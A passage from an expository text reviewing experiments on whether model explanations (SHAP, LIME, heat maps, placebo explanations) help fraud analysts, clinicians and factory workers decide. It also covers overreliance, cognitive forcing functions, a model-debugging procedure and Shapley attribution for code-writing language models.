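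| Order details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy fell almost to chance. Explanations seemed to restore at least half of the lost accuracy, but none of the three methods differed significantly from the score alone. The analysts all went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the differences.

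The analysts rated LIME as less helpful for working quickly than the other two methods. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, compared with 89 for SHAP. One feature appeared in almost 90% of LIME's explanations, so they hardly changed from one order to the next and did little to help analysts tell orders apart.

### The same analysts under realistic conditions

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts, retailer and explanation methods, but with orders the analysts had not seen. This time 15% of the orders were fraudulent, the actual rate among orders sent for review. The analysts could also pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The study added two placebo conditions, one showing features picked at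 random and the other showing irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main measure, because it treats all mistakes alike. An analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time and catch no fraud at all. Their alternative, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With the weights they chose after consulting the analysts, it works out as

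regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate orders blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

Approving a legitimate order counts as a gain of four times its value because the customer will probably return and spend more. Blocking one costs 0.8 times its value, since many customers pay another way and most come back. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value in lost goods, fees and further fraud.

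Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of which are fraudulent. If the analyst blocks 10 legitimate orders and approves 8 fraudulent ones, the accuracy is 82% and the regret is (800 + 2,400) / 34,000, or 9.4%. Approving every order would raise the accuracy to 85% but also raise the regret to 13.2%.

The times in the table include ten minutes for each order passed to a senior analyst.

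| Shown to the analysts | Regret | Accuracy | Seconds per order | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

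The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but did not significantly reduce regret. Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, but neither differed significantly from the results with the score alone.

Explanations from TreeInterpreter and LIME made the analysts more confident in their decisions. They said they were sure in 24% of cases with the score alone, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The rise to 27% with SHAP was not significant. Despite their extra confidence, the analysts passed on about as many orders as before. With the placebo explanations, their confidence fell to roughly its level with the score alone. They could evidently tell a poor explanation from a reasonable one, but their decisions were about equally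 good with both, perhaps because they hardly used the explanations to decide.

The score lowered accuracy in the 2021 study but raised it in the repeat. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic fraud rate in the 2021 study may have misled the analysts. Half of the orders were fraudulent, but analysts who saw the score approved more than three quarters of all orders, which would be sensible at a fraud rate of 15%. However, several parts of the design changed at once, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered.

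The studies disagree less about explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain in accuracy as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations did not significantly improve on the score alone, so neither study shows a benefit. Both also relied on the same three analysts, the only ones available, who did not get the feedback on their decisions that they normally would.

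### Eight kinds of Shapley value

In 2026 Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a larger study on whether it matters to users which version of the Shapley value a tool computes. The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews. Only five were professional fraud analysts, but many of the others knew machine learning well. The cases came from five datasets, covering card fraud, two kinds of consumer credit, income and health risks in pregnancy.

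For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and could look up the data behind it. Except in a control condition with no explanation, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley scores, with short captions such as "Age value of 70 is high". Each chart used one of eight Shapley variants, which differ in how they replace an absent feature. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Each participant worked under several conditions, and the analysis adjusted for case difficulty and participants' experience.

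The study reports its results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome in one condition by its odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If people without an explanation report strong confidence in 40% of cases, their odds are 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.5 would mean that people with an explanation have odds of 1, so they report strong confidence in 50% of cases. The probability is then a quarter higher, although the odds are higher by half.

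The table compares accuracy and confidence with the control condition, and clarity with the average across the variants. The 95% intervals are based on the study's standard errors.

| Variant | Absent features take | Accuracy | Confidence | Interval for confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | The value zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.94–1.53 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | Their average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.16–1.91 | 1.17 |
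| Uniform | Any value in a range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79–1.31 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | Values from random rows | 0.76 | 1.11 | 0.87–1.42 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 0.92–1.56 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23–2.02 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.20–2.00 | 1.25 |
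| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 1.02–1.65 | 0.68 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. The interval for the joint-marginal variant runs from about 0.81 to 1.74, so if people were right 70% of the time without explanations, their accuracy with this variant could be anywhere from about 65% to 80%. Errors in the model's score had a much clearer effect, sharply lowering the odds of a correct decision.

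According to the abstract, explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". The ratios for all eight variants are above 1, but the effect is clear only for the mean baseline, conditional and counterfactual variants. The filtered conditional variant is borderline, and the study does not list it among those that substantially raised confidence. The zero baseline, uniform, marginal and joint-marginal variants had no significant effect. The marginal result matters in practice because the SHAP package uses that variant by default.

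Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The concern is reasonable, but they did not report whether explanations made people follow the model's wrong predictions more often. Confidence could have risen without changing any decisions, as apparently happened with the three fraud analysts.

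There is also some doubt about what raised confidence. To compute all the variants in the same way, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the Shapley scores. For six variants, the networks' most important feature matched that of a direct calculation in 80 to 90% of cases. The match rate was only 63% for the conditional variant and 53% for the counterfactual one, the two with the largest effects on confidence, so participants who saw these variants were often looking at a rough approximation.

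### Good scores on automatic measures

The same study tested whether automatic measures of an explanation's quality predict what users think of it. Participants tended to find the filtered conditional variant confusing, even though it had the best insertion score. It also concentrated its scores on the fewest features, a property called sparsity that researchers often assume makes explanations easier to read. The zero baseline had the best deletion score but the worst rating for clarity.

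Across individual cases, stability and sparsity were no better signs of higher clarity or confidence than the insertion and deletion scores. Sparser explanations went with lower confidence. A team that chose a variant for its insertion or deletion score could therefore end up with one of the two that users found hardest to understand.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using the measures to check faithfulness, but not to predict how people will respond. Clarity is not a reliable guide to whether an explanation will help people either, because the variant that participants found clearest did not significantly improve their decisions.

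### Clinicians with a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

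The clinicians judged two patients unaided and six with a model's prediction. For three of the six, the prediction came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients.

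Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps reduced the loss by about 2 points, but this difference was not significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Even a 7.2-point reduction would have left more than a third of the loss.

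Anyone who could interpret these maps could see the fault. But a clinician who saw a highlight on the bones had to work out that the model was estimating the patient's age from the X-ray, and that age was a poor reason for the diagnosis. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. Although the clinicians also had symptoms and laboratory results to compare with the prediction, the biased models still misled them.

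### What the medical reviews found

Later reviews show that explanations have no consistent effect in medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 studies that tested whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

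These counts give small and large studies equal weight, and Jackson and colleagues included any feature that its designers intended as an explanation. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical work, and 12 used simulated models whose advice the researchers controlled. The review is therefore stronger evidence that results vary than it is of how often explanations help.

Some of the variation may come from the type of explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on similar examples or named concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. In *Evaluation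 of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), clinicians diagnosed genetic conditions from photographs of faces. They found the support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their overall performance.

Example images should be easier to check than a heat map, because a doctor can compare them with the patient's image. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues tested this in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) with 69 physicians, including 25 radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays. Some came with the model's diagnosis and four other X-rays in which physicians had confirmed the same condition.

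| Help given | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and similar X-rays | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that similar X-rays worked best, but the standard errors are 6 or 7 points, so the advantage could easily be due to chance. None of the aids clearly helped physicians when the model was wrong. Physicians without any help did just as badly on the same X-rays, which were probably harder cases, so the model's errors did not noticeably mislead the physicians who saw them.

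### Heat maps in a factory and in radiology

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence in favour of explanations. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected the same 200 images of circuit boards, of which 28 showed a defect such as a missing or wrong component. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board and the model's quality score from 0 to 100. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of where the inspected board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

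In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. They too saw either a score alone or a score and a heat map.

Because defects and lesions were rare, Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a person's accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and their accuracy on images without one. A worker who approved every board would be right on 86% of the images but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

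| | Workers, score only | Workers, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat maps significantly improved balanced accuracy in both experiments, without slowing people down. With the heat maps, the factory workers followed more of the model's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. The radiologists also followed more of the correct predictions, but overruled fewer of the wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues summarise both experiments by saying that explanations helped people overrule errors, but this was true only in the factory.

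The figures for wrong predictions also rest on very few images. The reported accuracy rates imply that each model made only five mistakes, one in 200 boards and the other in 50 X-rays. With the heat map, factory workers on average accepted about ten more correct predictions and caught half an error more. Nearly all of the additional correct decisions therefore came from workers no longer rejecting predictions that were right.

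On its own, the factory model had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, so workers without the map would have done better by copying its answers. Workers with the map did slightly better than the model on average, and 73% of them beat it. Radiologists with heat maps averaged 1.6 points more than the model alone.

### Checking an explanation against the case

Senoner and colleagues argue that the maps helped because experts could compare them with their own knowledge. In the factory, a worker could compare the highlighted spot with the picture of the faultless board and see whether a part was missing. Knowledge of the trade seems to have mattered little for this comparison. When the researchers repeated the task with non-expert online workers, the maps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers.

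A map can be useful in this way without being faithful to the model. If it directs the worker to a missing part, the worker can see that the board is defective, regardless of how the model reached its score. Senoner and colleagues did not test maps made without the model, so their experiments cannot show whether people benefited from an explanation of the model or just from being told where to look.

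The other tasks offered less opportunity to check:

| Task | What the explanation gave | What the user could check | What still needed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | A place on the board | Whether it differed from a faultless board | Very little |
| Lung lesions | A place on the X-ray | Whether something was visible there | Whether it was a lesion |
| Respiratory failure | A place on the X-ray | What part of the body it showed | Whether that part was relevant to the diagnosis |
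| Fraud review | A list of features and scores | Whether the order had those features | Whether they meant fraud |

A fraud analyst can confirm that an order came from a new email address, but many honest customers have new addresses too. The retailer may not learn that an order was fraudulent until the cardholder disputes the charge. In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts asked for explanations they could check against other data or their team's usual practice. They also wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been.

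These differences could explain the results, but so could how often the models were right. Both of Senoner and colleagues' models were right on at least 90% of the images, so anything that persuaded people to agree with them more often would have improved people's accuracy. The fraud analysts saw only orders on which the model was uncertain, so they had less to gain from agreeing with it. The factory workers' success in overruling the model's errors is evidence that they did more than agree with it, but that evidence comes from only five boards.

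Even when checking works, it usually tests the prediction, not the model. A worker who finds a missing part knows that the board is defective, but not whether the model would detect the same defect under different lighting. The experiment with biased models is more relevant to debugging, because the clinicians had to recognise that the model had a bad reason for its predictions.

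## What makes people believe an explanation and what makes them check it

The clinicians who followed biased models were shown heat maps that marked the patients' bones, which was evidence against those models. Researchers disagree about why people accept explanations that ought to make them suspicious. Some think an explanation reassures people whatever it contains, much as some of the data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues trusted tools because they were popular. Others think people weigh, perhaps without noticing, whether checking is worth the effort. Designers who hold the first view will try to make people stop and think, while those who hold the second will try to make checking quicker.

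### Explanations without information

The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues approached 120 people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. When the request was for only five pages, 60% agreed if they were given no reason, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing to the request.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect in software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. They planned a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, and another saw real ones, which included how certain the system was. A third saw placebo explanations, such as one saying that the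 app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them.

| Explanation | Chose the salad | Found the explanations' scope and content right | Median trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 |
| Placebo | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 |
| Real | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 |

These results are only suggestive because each group had only ten people. The placebo also had some content, since it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people who chose the salad explained that they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the appearance of a reason did.

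Other experiments found that poor explanations reduced people's trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), fewer people followed an AI's predictions about Eurovision songs when they were given plausible but unfaithful explanations than when they were given none. The fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study also became less confident when the explanations listed random features.

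People may be easier to satisfy with an explanation when they have nothing to compare it with. Anyone can see that a highlighted patch misses the object in a photograph, but few people can judge how an app should calculate a diet. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation, because otherwise researchers cannot tell whether an explanation's content caused its effect.

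### Understanding that shrinks under questioning

People tend to think they know how a bicycle or the tides work until someone asks them to explain. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether SHAP produces this illusion in people without technical training. They observed 40 people and then ran the study online with 107 more. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The colour of each cell showed how much a feature contributed to the prediction. Participants were less confident that they understood the model after the researchers tested their understanding.

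The set-up shows how such an illusion can arise. The model used seven features, five with two possible values, one with three and one with four. That allows 384 kinds of applicant, and participants saw at most 16 of them. Someone who has seen a bad credit record raise the risk in several requests may feel they know the rule, although the same record might matter much less for another kind of applicant.

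A feeling of understanding still has some value, since it was associated with more accurate chart reading in Kaur and colleagues' survey. Practitioners can test their understanding by predicting the model's output for a few new cases before running it.

### Explanations that leave out the fault

More worryingly, people may read an explanation carefully and still approve a flawed model because the explanation omits the flaw. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) shows how this can happen even when an explanation has perfect fidelity, meaning that it reproduces every prediction of the model.

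Suppose a model refuses loans to members of one ethnic group. In the bank's data, all members of that group live in district 7, and nobody else does. The explanation "refuses applicants from district 7" then matches the model's decision on every applicant, even though the model does not use the district. A reviewer who considers location a fair criterion would approve the model.

Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote software that builds explanations from features users consider relevant and avoids those they consider problematic. In a study, these explanations misled experts in law and criminal justice into trusting a model they had reason to reject. Expertise offers little protection here, because experts are convinced by explanations that match their own idea of a good reason.

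The same thing can happen without intent to deceive when a team keeps whichever tool agrees with its experts. Changing an applicant's ethnic group but not their district will expose the problem, because the model's prediction will change and the explanation's will not. Comparing the explanation with the model's predictions on existing data will not expose it.

### When checking is worth the effort

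Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People compare the effort of checking with what they stand to gain, and accept the AI's answer if checking seems too costly. In a simplified form, checking a case pays if

c < p × q × e

where c is the time the check takes, p is the probability that the model is wrong, q is the share of its mistakes that the check would catch, and e is the time lost if a mistake gets through. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of cases and each missed mistake costs 30 minutes.

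| Way of checking | Time per case (c) | Mistakes caught (q) | Average time saved (p × q × e) | Worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redo the case by hand | 10 minutes | All | 6 minutes | No |
| Follow an explanation that proves the answer | 2 minutes | All | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Read scores that seldom expose a mistake | 2 minutes | 1 in 10 | 0.6 minutes | No |

If a missed mistake wasted two hours, the checks would save four times as much time, and all three would save more time than they took. The margin would be small for reading the scores, which would take 2 minutes and save 2.4.

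People have to guess these quantities. A data leak makes their guesses worse. A model with a leaked column gets nearly all its test cases right, so errors seem very unlikely and checking seems like a waste of time.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online workers. The workers solved mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was real. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

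| What the researchers varied | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| A highlighted path or no explanation | No clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares; lower with the path in mazes of 50 × 50 |
| A highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | Higher with written directions, in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the mistake was | Lower when it was more obvious; zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
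| A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | Lower with the larger bonus |

These results mostly fit the account. A highlighted path saves little work in a small maze, which people can solve at a glance, but a lot in a large one. Written directions take so long to follow that they did no better than showing the suggested exit alone. The medium mazes fit less well, because the researchers had predicted that the path would help there too. The figure of zero comes from 15 people, who each saw only about three wrong suggestions.

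In a fifth experiment, participants could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for one with both the suggestion and an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. They evidently valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work, although 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

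### Whether the explanation allows a check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. A maze is an unusually favourable case, because a complete path proves that an exit is right. They compare it to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A passage from a trusted source can likewise confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighting a reviewer's praise for a film's special effects does not show whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

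Fok and Weld collected 29 earlier results and asked whether people and the AI together had done better than either alone. In 21 they had not. In three they had, but they also had without explanations. Only five results showed a benefit from explanations, and these were the only five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. They made this judgement themselves after the results had appeared, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. Senoner and colleagues' later factory experiment, in which workers could check each highlighted spot for themselves, supports the idea that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer.

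For some decisions, people cannot verify the AI's advice in advance. Two loan applicants may fill in identical forms, and one may repay while the other defaults. The lender cannot learn which is which from an explanation of the prediction. Fok and Weld therefore object to calling reliance appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right, and would judge people by whether they follow the AI when it is likely to do better than they would.

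Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and suggest that explanations may be more useful for debugging. There is good reason to think so, because in debugging the claim to verify is about the model, and the practitioner can test it by running the model. Faithfulness also matters more in debugging. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to a single decision, since an unfaithful explanation can still contain a valid proof of the answer. In debugging, an unfaithful explanation may lead the practitioner to waste time testing the wrong feature.

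### Where the account fits poorly

People who read placebo explanations, such as a statement that the algorithm needs someone's age, reported more trust in the diet app. The effort of checking cannot explain this result, because such statements do not make a diet any easier to check.

The effect of higher stakes is also less simple than the maze experiments suggest. In Johnson (2026), *Raising the Stakes*, people with more at stake took longer over their decisions but followed a model's wrong advice more often. The 52 participants looked for an invented disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks, with advice from a model that was right on 28 of the 40 pictures. One group read that the disease was mild and expected a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group read that it was life-threatening and expected £4.50, with a threshold of 90%.

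One explanation is that extra effort helps only when people can tell whether they have found the right answer. They can check a maze by tracing the path, but looking longer at an ambiguous picture may only make them less sure. In that case, q in the formula would be low. But people who made that calculation would have spent less time checking, not more. Johnson suggests that participants may have deferred to the model under pressure. The experiment was small and did not include explanations. The two groups also rated the task as equally important, so the difference in stakes may have felt smaller than the researcher intended.

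### Making people think before they accept

Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid jumping to a diagnosis. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 online workers. Participants saw a picture of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and then chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. With ordinary explanations, its advice appeared at once. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

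| On meals where the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient | Accepted the AI's ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | n/a |
| Ordinary explanations | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much better on these meals if they never saw the AI's advice. Across all the meals, people were no more accurate with the forcing designs than with ordinary explanations (57% against 56%). Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people follow fewer of the AI's correct suggestions.

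Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people least liked the designs that reduced overreliance most. In a direct comparison of the designs, participants found the forcing designs more complex, but their ratings of trust and of how much they would like to use the system did not differ significantly. The evidence for the trade-off is that people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation could also arise because people who notice the AI's mistakes come to like the system less.

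The benefit may also depend on the user. When the AI was wrong about a meal, forcing raised the share of fully correct choices from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Other people showed no significant gain on that measure, although both groups got better at finding the right ingredient.

### Deciding first

Asking people to decide before they see the advice is perhaps the easiest of the three forcing designs to adopt. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three, so their result does not show that this one works by itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments offer some support for it. Seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting its errors, but not when they had made their own estimate first.

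A larger and more direct test found the opposite. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong on four of the 15 cases. About half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. The others decided first and could change their answer after seeing it. Deciding first significantly increased overreliance, raising the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 58%. Someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong advice would then accept about 61% of it.

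The participants who decided first were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction. Across both groups, final decisions were right 73% of the time, as often as the AI. The result may not carry over to debugging, because participants could not investigate anything and the simulated explanations contained no clue to a systematic fault. But it is a good reason not to assume that forming an opinion first protects people from bad advice.

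### Evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

Tim Miller has proposed that AI systems stop recommending answers and instead let users form their own hypotheses and ask for evidence for and against each one. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested a simple version of this with 375 people, who estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. SHAP supplied the evidence by sorting each individual's characteristics into those that raised the model's estimate and those that lowered it.

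The score was the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over the four cases. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

| Help given | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 |

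The differences were not significant, but with only four cases per person the scores were noisy, so a modest benefit or harm could have gone undetected. Only 63% of the people who could request evidence looked at both sides for every case, although a perfect score would have earned them £6. People with any help from the AI also mentioned fewer of the individuals' characteristics when describing their decisions, which suggests that they left some of the thinking to the AI.

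Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues (2024) in which evidence without a recommendation did improve decisions. Participants sorted house prices into low, medium and high using six features, whereas the income task had 20, and they could see some of the evidence from the start. Either difference could explain the better result.

Other attempts to prompt reflection have also had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) studied meal planning for people with diabetes and found that questions from the AI that encouraged users to think did not significantly improve their accuracy. Each design had only 18 participants, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. In Raees and Papangelis' review of 22 experiments, the remedies and other interventions helped people rely on AI appropriately in seven cases, made their reliance less appropriate in five, and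 had no clear effect in six.

### A checking procedure for debugging

A practitioner debugging a model can change the input and run the model again, which participants in these experiments could not do. The following procedure uses explanations to suggest tests and the model's outputs to decide their results. The numbers are invented for a hypothetical model trained on the SBA loans, including the leaked loan term.

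1. **State the suspected fault and what follows from it.** The practitioner suspects that the model treats whole-year terms as safe. If so, adding one month to a 60-month loan should raise the predicted risk sharply. Writing this down before opening a chart makes it harder to explain away an odd result.
2. **Choose inputs that contain the suspected pattern, and similar ones that do not.** The practitioner picks 100 loans with a term of 60 months and 100 with a term of 61.
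3. **Compare the explanations of the two groups.** If the loan term lowers the risk in one group and raises it in the other, the suspicion becomes more plausible. If not, the tool may have missed the fault, so the practitioner still goes on to the next step.
4. **Change the input and count how often the prediction moves.** With one month added, the predicted risk rises by more than 10 percentage points for 92 of the 60-month loans and for 3 of the 61-month loans. The second figure matters because it shows how little an extra month normally does.
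5. **Try the tool on a planted fault.** The team trains one copy of the model on data with a similar leak and another on data without it. A colleague who does not know which is which examines both with the tool. If the colleague cannot tell them apart, a reassuring chart of the real model means little.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but nobody seems to have tested whether practitioners who follow all of it find more faults.

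| Step | Evidence | What is only advice |
|---|---|---|
| State the fault first | After a warning, testers in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study rejected the faulty model only if they used TCAV | That writing down a suspicion helps practitioners find faults |
| Choose inputs that contain it | Heat maps cannot mark a tag in pictures that have none | How many inputs to examine |
| Compare the explanations | Attributions often mark a visible signal that the viewer already knows about | That a difference in scores reliably points to a fault |
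| Change the input | Lapuschkin and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues confirmed real faults this way | How large a change in the prediction should count |
| Plant a fault | Researchers have used planted faults to show which tools miss them | That a tool that finds a planted fault will also find a natural one |

If changing the suspected column does not change the prediction, the practitioner has ruled out only the fault that this test could reveal. Another column may carry the same leaked information, so the practitioner should also look for columns closely correlated with the suspected one and change them together. The suspicion need not come from an explanation tool, since the people who recorded the data may already know of a problem.

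## Explanations of language models

A practitioner can check a loan model by adding a month to the term and measuring how far the predicted risk moves. A language model, a neural network that writes text one word or word fragment (a token) at a time, returns a paragraph or a program instead of a number. The practitioner must first decide what counts as a change in the output. Language models also allow two kinds of explanation that a loan model does not. They can write out reasons for their answers, and other software can translate their internal activity into words. Both kinds are plausible because they are easy to read, but that doesn't show they are faithful.

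### Attribution for code

Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, adapted the Shapley value to models that write or summarise code. Their tool, FeatureSHAP, works in four steps:

1. Split the prompt into meaningful parts. For written instructions, another language model makes the split. For code, a parser separates the function's first line from the statements below it.
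2. Delete different combinations of parts and run the model on what is left.
3. Score each new output from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the original output.
4. Calculate Shapley values with this similarity as the winnings, and scale them to add up to 1.

Splitting a prompt of 200 tokens into eight parts reduces the number of possible combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. It also makes the explanation readable for developers, who would learn little from a score for each word fragment.

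Suppose a prompt has two parts, "sort the names" and "ignore capital letters", and the output's similarity to the original output is 0.1 with neither part, 0.7 with only the first, 0.2 with only the second and 1 with both. The first part adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.7. The second part adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its value is 0.2. Scaled to add up to 1, the scores are 0.78 and 0.22.

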